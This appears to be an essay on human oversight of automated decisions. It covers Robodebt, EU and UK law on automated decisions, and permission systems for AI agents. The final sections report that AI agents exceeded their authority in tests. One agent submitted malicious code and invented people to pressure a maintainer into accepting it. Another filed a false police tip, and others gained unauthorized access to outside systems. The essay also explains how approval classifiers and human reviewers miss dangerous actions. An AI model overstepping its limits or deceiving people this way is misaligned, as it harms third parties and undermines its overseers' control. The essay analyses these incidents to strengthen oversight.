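The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 was the first official attempt to say what individuals had done. It concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services in 2017, knew the system was issuing inaccurate debt notices, according to a passage in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to a passage read out by his political opponent Bill Shorten (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

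In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption body's inspector found that its own commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals. The investigation that followed led to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published on 11 March.

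| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission's allegation | Finding in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Did nothing to ensure Cabinet knew about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: he intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
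| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Held back unwelcome legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and hid the legal problem from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Knew the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | Not corrupt |

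Withnell and Wilson had both retired from the public service. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its power to compel witnesses to answer gave the public a fuller explanation, but it also made a trial less likely, because a criminal court could not use the key admissions they made.

Federal police, the public service commission and heads of departments also investigated allegations that the Royal Commission referred to them. The attorney-general told parliament in March 2026 that every inquiry had finished, and nobody had faced criminal charges. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that a Services Australia employee alleges she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

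The two corruption findings concern lies told to colleagues and to the Ombudsman, not responsibility for the unlawful debts themselves. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who led the investigation, agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but wrote that serious maladministration is often not corruption.

### What a minister can be expected to know

Kilgour disagreed with the Royal Commission about Morrison, finding that he had no reason to notice a problem. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members worked mostly from summaries. Ministers treated a finished proposal as a guarantee from department heads that they had dealt with the legal questions. She thought that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the plan better and that it complied with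 the law. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that Morrison welcomed the findings and said the departments' advice was wrong.

Under Australia's convention of ministerial responsibility, an elected minister answers to parliament for what their department does, even when the minister is not personally at fault. Kilgour acknowledged the convention but was investigating dishonesty. Her conclusion that Morrison was not corrupt therefore leaves him answerable under the convention, but it carries only political sanctions, and a minister can survive those or leave office before they are imposed.

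If Kilgour is right, her reason for clearing Morrison also shows a serious weakness in system-level authorization. The people whose approval was supposed to matter had too many proposals to examine any closely. They were in much the same position as Knight's chief executive, who signed a certificate based on other people's assurances.

### Would someone checking each case have stopped it?

On one reading, Robodebt did harm because it removed people from the process. The old compliance officers would have asked the casual worker's employer when she worked, which would have cleared the false debt. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that officials had previously averaged incomes "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Staff also saw mistakes unrelated to averaging, such as the system counting one job twice. In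 January 2017, a Centrelink worker complained that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided. The department publicly dismissed her claims but recognised the need for a manual check.

Human labour also limited the damage a bad rule could do, because a department that could review only 20,000 files a year could not have sent 20,000 letters a week.

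On the other reading, the rule itself was unlawful, and staff who applied it by hand would have made the same mistake. The best evidence for this is that staff did make it in 2015, when the department ran a manual version before the online system was ready. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt if nobody replied. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists this "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as one of Robodebt's versions. The department later hired large numbers of temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, but averaging continued.

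Better-informed approval might have prevented all of this. Kilgour concluded that, with competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would very likely have approved the plan only with new legislation, if at all.

The second reading explains more, but the first is right about what the old officers did. They investigated cases and had the power to demand records from employers, whereas the staff in 2015 processed cases under a rule they had no authority to question. Either group would have satisfied a requirement that a human approve each debt, but only the old officers would have protected the casual worker.

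The tribunal's decisions further complicate the second reading. Its members judged individual cases, and because they were independent of the department, they could reject the rule behind a debt as well as the amount. But their decisions helped only the people who appealed. Human review on request can correct a decision without changing the rule, unless someone has to act on the reviewers' findings.

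"Authorization without knowledge" describes 2015 better than the years afterwards. Accounts differ even on what officials knew in 2015. The Royal Commission thought nobody closely involved could have believed that the legal problem had gone away, while Kilgour accepted that some officials honestly saw averaging as an old practice. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many false debts, and by August 2018 Social Services had a law firm's opinion on file. Informing the people in charge was no longer enough, so someone had to be able to make them stop. Two recipients eventually did so through the courts.

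The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended changes that mostly fit the view that humans need only answer for the system. Under its recommendations, officials would attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals. Agencies that automate decisions would publish their rules for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review, and the government would consider a body to audit such systems. None of the recommendations on automation requires an official to approve each decision, though another recommendation is for staff to consider each person's circumstances before they start recovering a debt.

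The government had implemented the recommendations about legal advice by February 2026. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that a private member's bill introduced that September would also require human oversight of automated government decisions. How much this oversight would help depends on whether the overseer is allowed to look for evidence and challenge the rule, as the tribunal members could, or only to apply it by hand.

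## European rights to a human decision

The European Union already has a law like the one the Australian bill proposes, and it covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software with no human intervention.

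Although Article 22 calls this a right, nobody has to claim it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated it as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if the person never objects. An organisation may still leave a decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests; or
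- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

Article 22 therefore starts out close to per-decision oversight, but its exceptions often reduce it to human review on request. A lender that can rely on the contract exception doesn't need anyone to look at an application until the applicant complains. A lender can also add a human to the process and argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply at all. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on what the human has to do.

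### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells credit scores. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group does. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal which facts it had counted or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

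If SCHUFA was right, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because the lender had made the decision and only SCHUFA knew how the score worked. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the regulator to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU thought that treating such a score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and SCHUFA owed people meaningful information about the logic involved. The Wiesbaden court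 seriously doubted that German law provided an exception, because that law regulated how lenders used scores, not how agencies produced them.

The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that can do so. It also means that a score is still an automated decision if a bank employee approves whatever it implies. Judge Drozd similarly refused to accept that a medical director's click was enough in the Cigna case.

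Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. That reliance is a weakness, because a scoring agency may not control how much weight a bank gives its scores. The same score could be a decision at a bank that always follows it but only advice at a bank whose staff often overrule it.

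### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

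The bigger change is that most solely automated decisions are now lawful. The remaining prohibition, in Article 22B, mainly covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion, and it has exceptions. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

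A British lender can therefore approve its software once, let it refuse applicants and wait for any objections. The hospital that ranks patients by software cannot do this as easily, because it uses health data. If assigning a place on the waiting list counts as a significant decision, the hospital would need the patients' explicit consent or a law that authorised the ranking for reasons of substantial public interest. Without either, a person would have to be meaningfully involved in each ranking.

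The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published in March, explains what human involvement in a decision would require. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have the power to alter the decision, and review it while it can still be changed. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that spot checks are not enough, and Inside Privacy reports that designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Under this guidance, people who design, approve and sample a system have taken no part in its individual decisions. British law mostly permits system-level authorization, but treats the results as automated decisions that people can challenge.

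This gives organisations an incentive to add human reviewers in name only. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review is a compliance task in its own right and also helps to settle whether a decision is solely automated. A lender that adds a reviewer to every refusal can say that Article 22C no longer applies. If the reviewer approves each refusal without considering it, and nobody finds out, the applicant gets neither a human judgment nor the right to demand one. A lender that admits to using software alone has to offer that right.

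It is unclear how often this happens, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The test for meaningful involvement is also unsettled. The government can make regulations about what counts, with Parliament's approval, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

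The same Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would damage an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a sensible substitute for a right to complain, since nobody can contest a decision they don't know about. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decisions are "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that an officer could have changed but never looked at would not count.

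### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system as well as the decision. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

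1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
5. interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require the overseer to examine any particular decision. If the hospital's software counted as high-risk, a doctor would have to be able to override the ranking, but nobody would have to approve each patient's place. The overseer in Article 14 is therefore on the loop, though the organisation can choose to put them in the loop.

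Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an overseer has these capacities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course on automation bias, but not whether any of them would notice a wrong ranking.

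### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Humans must approve each match, and nobody may act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act's preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. That can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong medical or hiring decision can also ruin someone's life. A likelier reason for treating matches differently is that they are relatively easy to check. Two people can check a match by comparing two photographs, but they have no similar way to check a prediction that an applicant will repay a loan.

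A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each would accept half of all wrong matches. Both would accept 25 out of 100 wrong matches if their errors are independent, but as many as 50 if they are fooled by the same strong resemblance. The preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. They might well share the same training and the same trust in the software.

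The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A shop that wants to ban a suspected thief would need two people to confirm the match, while a police force might need only one, or none. The need for speed, as in a search for a kidnapped child, might justify an exemption for emergencies, but this exemption isn't limited to them.

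### A timetable that keeps moving

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it.

| High-risk AI systems | When Article 14 applies |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as biometrics, hiring, education and border control | From 2 December 2027 |
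| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in service before those dates | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules*, the European Commission defended the delay as a way to get standards and other support tools in place first. But the treatment of older systems could matter more than the delay. A company that puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to make it fit for human oversight. Until the delay ends, and perhaps for longer, a rejected applicant in the EU would have to rely mainly on Article 22.

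### A hearing before the decision or after it

An accurate system might still treat people unfairly if none of them can get a hearing. A credit score describes how people like OQ tend to behave. If she missed her payments during an illness and has since gone back to work, the score won't reflect that unless someone thought to include it. A person who heard her explanation might decide that the usual prediction didn't fit.

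In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, describes the same problem in government. He explains that judges, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone equally by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and they have no formula for balancing the two. Green cites Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, and Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

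Under Binns's argument, fewer decisions need a human than under per-decision oversight, but the human has to do more. The argument gives no reason to have someone approve a calculation in which personal circumstances don't matter. Where they do matter, it isn't enough for a reviewer to see a score and a file. The reviewer has to be able to hear from the person, understand what they say and change the result. Very few systems with a human in the loop allow this.

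A right to contest a decision afterwards might give people a hearing more often than a requirement that someone, such as a bank clerk, approve each decision. By then the person knows what went wrong and can offer evidence that wasn't in the file, and the reviewer has a specific complaint to consider. An organisation can also spend an hour on each disputed case more easily than on every case. Older ICO guidance quotes European regulators as saying the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

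The usual problem with a right to contest is that hardly anyone uses it, as with refused insurance claims. People also can't contest reasons they were never given, as happened to OQ. The right therefore works only if the organisation admits that software made the decision and explains the decision. The organisation should also wait for the review before enforcing the decision. Waiting would have spared many Robodebt victims from paying money they didn't owe.

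For a loan, a hearing afterwards is probably better than a hurried review beforehand, because the lender can still lend the money. A hearing does much less for someone the police have already arrested because of a wrong match, since it can't undo a night in a cell. The case for human judgment in advance is strongest where the harm can't be undone, so the exception for law enforcement in Article 14(5) is hard to defend.

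### Forty-one policies

Green's main concern is whether human oversight works at all. He surveyed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial tools for assessing risk in American criminal justice and child welfare. He defines human oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to oversight of individual decisions.

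He found two flaws. The first is that the policies assume people can perform the oversight functions assigned to them. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of these functions. The experiments on heart sounds and mammograms mostly support his conclusion.

The second flaw follows from the first. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the human is supposed to catch its mistakes. Washington State, for example, allows government agencies to use facial recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". If that review doesn't work, the requirement has made the technology easier to adopt but no safer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to be checking. Elish's moral crumple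 zone describes the same shift of blame, but Green argues that legislators can create one by statute.

The second criticism, that oversight requirements make bad algorithms more acceptable, is harder to prove than the first. Proving it would require evidence that governments would have rejected those algorithms without the requirements. A government that wanted to save money might have adopted the same algorithm with no human check.

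### What real oversight would need

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why adding a human can fail even when the human and the machine are each good at their own tasks. Together they form a new system with its own faults, and somebody has to design that system as a whole. Lawmakers tend to assume instead that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes the professors' 2023 warning that combining a human and a machine can produce "the worst of both worlds". The human may slow down the machine and make it less consistent, or the machine's speed may stop the human from thinking properly.

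The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing automated some adjustments to the plane's stabiliser and relied on the pilots to handle anything unusual. But it hadn't given them enough information or training to override the automation in an emergency, and two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024):

- **Means.** The system lets the overseer intervene and override it.
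- **Information.** The overseer can get the facts needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- **Agency.** The overseer is really able to override a decision when that is appropriate.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer is trying to make the outcome fair and to protect the people affected.

Article 14 covers the means and the information fairly well, but agency depends more on the employer. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but a better-designed screen wouldn't have helped them much, because they were overworked, they had little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

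An overseer's intentions are even harder to legislate for. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that wasn't. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An overseer who shares the employer's aims may see nothing to correct. The EDPS also blames intentions for Robodebt, saying staff processed notices to meet targets, but that can't explain the many debts that nobody reviewed.

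The EDPS also advises organisations to give reviewers enough time and protect them from punishment when they override the system. It recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. This is close to the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although the EDPS offers it as good practice, not as a reading of the law.

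### Justifying the system first

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. First, the agency would explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task, even with a human in charge. Second, the public would have to review and approve the published justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green opposes both banning algorithms and letting them decide without human oversight.

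This is system-level authorization with a higher standard of proof. An agency could no longer answer doubts about its software by promising that an official would check each case. It would have to test whether officials catch the software's errors, perhaps by planting some, and abandon the plan if they didn't.

Robodebt also had top-level approval, but under Green's scheme outsiders would see the justification first. A welfare lawyer who read about the averaging could have objected before anyone received a letter. But this only works if the agency describes its plan honestly, and the Robodebt proposal left the averaging out. Somebody outside government must also have the time and skill to read such documents, which may be unlikely for the hundredth algorithm an agency adopts.

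Green wrote his proposal for governments, which owe the public an explanation that a lender may not. The EDPS cites a broader scheme by Johann Laux (2023), based on the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for their own people to fail. Under his scheme, any organisation that automates decisions would have to justify doing so in a detailed report, rotate its overseers so that they don't grow too close to the people they supervise, and disclose whether its human oversight is genuine or only symbolic. People harmed by a decision could also challenge the oversight in court. Cigna would have had to disclose from the start what a medical director's signature meant.

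## AI agents that ask permission before acting

When a bank refuses a loan, it is clear which decision a human would have to review. This is less clear for an AI agent, which makes hundreds of small decisions during one task, most of which affect nobody. The agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. It chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, until the task seems finished. An agent asked to fix one bug may search fifty files, make several edits and run a dozen tests, none of which the programmer specified.

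The first safeguard was to make the agent ask before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally requested approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A person therefore had to approve almost every step that could change anything. This made sense for a new kind of tool, since one mistaken command can erase a week's work and the user knows what she wanted. But she couldn't leave the agent to do a long task unattended.

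### What people do with the requests

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

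Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have achieved very little.

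The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But people may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

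When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single actions. Some of those plans probably just needed improving, but users do seem to read them. The hospital director is in a similar position if she can judge a rule for ranking patients but not thousands of separate rankings.

### Permissions set in advance

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without asking, partly because programmers can review and reverse such edits. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions against more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the company. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or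 asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The arrangement resembles the automatic limits on brokers' orders, except that a model has to interpret many of the rules.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate component that decides when an agent needs a human and which human to ask. The component would call on someone when an action could have serious consequences, when the model's confidence is low, or when a case is unfamiliar. Cheng and Cheng add that if people keep approving similar actions, it may be safe to automate them. That inference looks risky given that testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, because a company could end up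 automating mistakes its staff had stopped noticing.

To compare the two arrangements, suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software. She means only the 30 old branches on her own computer, but her team keeps another ten on a shared server. The agent deletes branches one at a time. In the second arrangement, her settings let it delete finished branches on her computer but require approval for any deletion on the server.

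| Step | Approval for every command | Permissions set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the branches and check which are finished | 2 requests | Goes ahead |
| Delete 30 branches on her computer | 30 requests | Goes ahead |
| Delete 10 branches on the server | 10 requests | One request, listing all ten |

In the first arrangement, she approves 32 harmless commands before she reaches a similar-looking one that could destroy a colleague's work. In the second, the agent asks her only about that command. Anthropic records a real example of this danger, in which an agent deleted branches from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction.

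Auto mode has to work out what the user has already agreed to, and it sometimes gets this wrong. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. Al-Mawardi dealt with the same problem by ruling that a caliph who says only "Look to what is mine" has appointed nobody. The classifier made the mistake even though its instructions are similarly strict, telling it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

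### How overseers lose their skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people become worse at judging agents' requests, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, sending people fewer requests would not help much.

Developers build AI agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance, and test for, everything an agent might do wrong. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it works, usually the user, who is also trying to get her own job done. She has to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results, while automation bias inclines her to accept them.

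Over time, the person approving an agent's actions also stops doing the work herself and gets worse at recognising when it has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. The operator has to step in only when something rare and difficult happens, and by then she is out of practice. Someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill.

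They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can train the next version of a system on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will favour such summaries, and users of the next version will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within one session. The claim that agents cause a lasting loss of skill depends more on research into other kinds of automation, users' reports, and early work on writing essays with chatbots. The feedback loop is a prediction.

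One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. Authorizing actions is harder for that reason, but people might still learn to do it. Their other reply, that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time, is more convincing.

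None of their proposals is simply to ask for approval more often. They want developers to:

- reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgment;
- group related actions so that the user can review them together;
- ask her, when the stakes are high, what assumption her approval depends on.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to give overseers breaks, rotate them, test them with planted errors, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and make sure that overseers don't benefit from approving the work. They acknowledge that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

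Much of this suits a large company better than a freelancer, who has nobody to rotate with and always benefits when her own agent finishes the job. The proposals also partly conflict with Bainbridge's point, because an agent that rarely asks saves the user's attention for important decisions but gives her less practice at making them. Approving a plan is also worth much less if nobody checks that the agent followed it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

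### A reviewer with no stake in the agent's task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. To find out what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In ten of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations without being asked to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total.

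In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The maintainer was in the loop, like a user who approves an agent's commands, but had a much better chance of judging well. The maintainer had one proposed change to consider, rather than the latest of forty, and gained nothing if the agent finished its task. A member of the public who suspected the code also helped by examining it in an isolated environment.

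AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. A busier maintainer might have given in to the invented people. The maintainer had also never agreed to be a safeguard for a government test, so the refusal prevented harm but did not make the maintainer answerable for the agent.

That duty fell mainly on AISI. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, contacted those affected and published an account of its own mistakes. For example, it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

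### Eighty-one days

On 18 July 2026, during an Anthropic exercise, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

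The false tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed that week. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every government agency involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. Police officials met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

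A party that answers for a harm should do all of these things, but Anthropic could not do any of them until somebody there noticed the tip. The company was clearly responsible, since it had developed the model, deployed it and set the task. But nobody can explain or correct an act they don't know about, so a promise to answer for an agent is worth little without a way to find out what it has done.

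Finding out what agents have done is difficult when they do so much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan missed another set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about 77 years of full-time work. The company therefore relies on AI to find out what its AI has done, and it must also answer for the quality of that search.

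### Developer, company and user

Outside the developer's own tests, up to three parties authorize an agent, and each knows something the others don't.

The developer decides whether the model is fit to release and what it may do by default. The developer has test results and can see patterns across many users, but doesn't know which server holds the only copy of a customer's work. The company that deploys the agent knows its own systems and decides what the agent can reach, though it usually has to trust the developer about the model. When auto mode first came out, teams needed an administrator's approval to use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. The user knows what she meant by her instruction but often knows little else, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight nevertheless falls almost entirely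 on her.

Default settings shift some of the decision back to the developer. A user who has never chosen a setting gets a notice, and her new sessions then start in auto mode. It is hard to argue that she knowingly authorized the classifier to approve actions for her. Anthropic largely made that choice, so it should answer for more of the consequences than if she had found the setting and switched it on.

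It seems fair for each party to answer for what it could have known and changed. If an agent deletes a colleague's branches from the server, the user would answer for a vague instruction, the company for letting the agent delete other people's work, and the developer for a classifier that failed to block the command. But the colleague shouldn't have to work out who was most at fault. The company should probably answer first, because it gave the agent access to the server and can inspect its records. It could then claim against the developer, much as a British insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car and then recovers the money. This doesn't help when a private individual's agent harms a stranger, because there is no such company to answer first. The stranger would have to deal with a user who may understand very little about the agent, or a developer who never knew about the task.

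### Approving what nobody can fully predict

In Kasule's example, a hunter knows everything his dog may do, even if he can't tell which deer it will catch. People who approve an agent lack that knowledge. The extent and severity of what the agents did surprised even AISI's staff, who test models professionally.

A model's answers about whether an action is harmful don't reliably predict whether it will take that action. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

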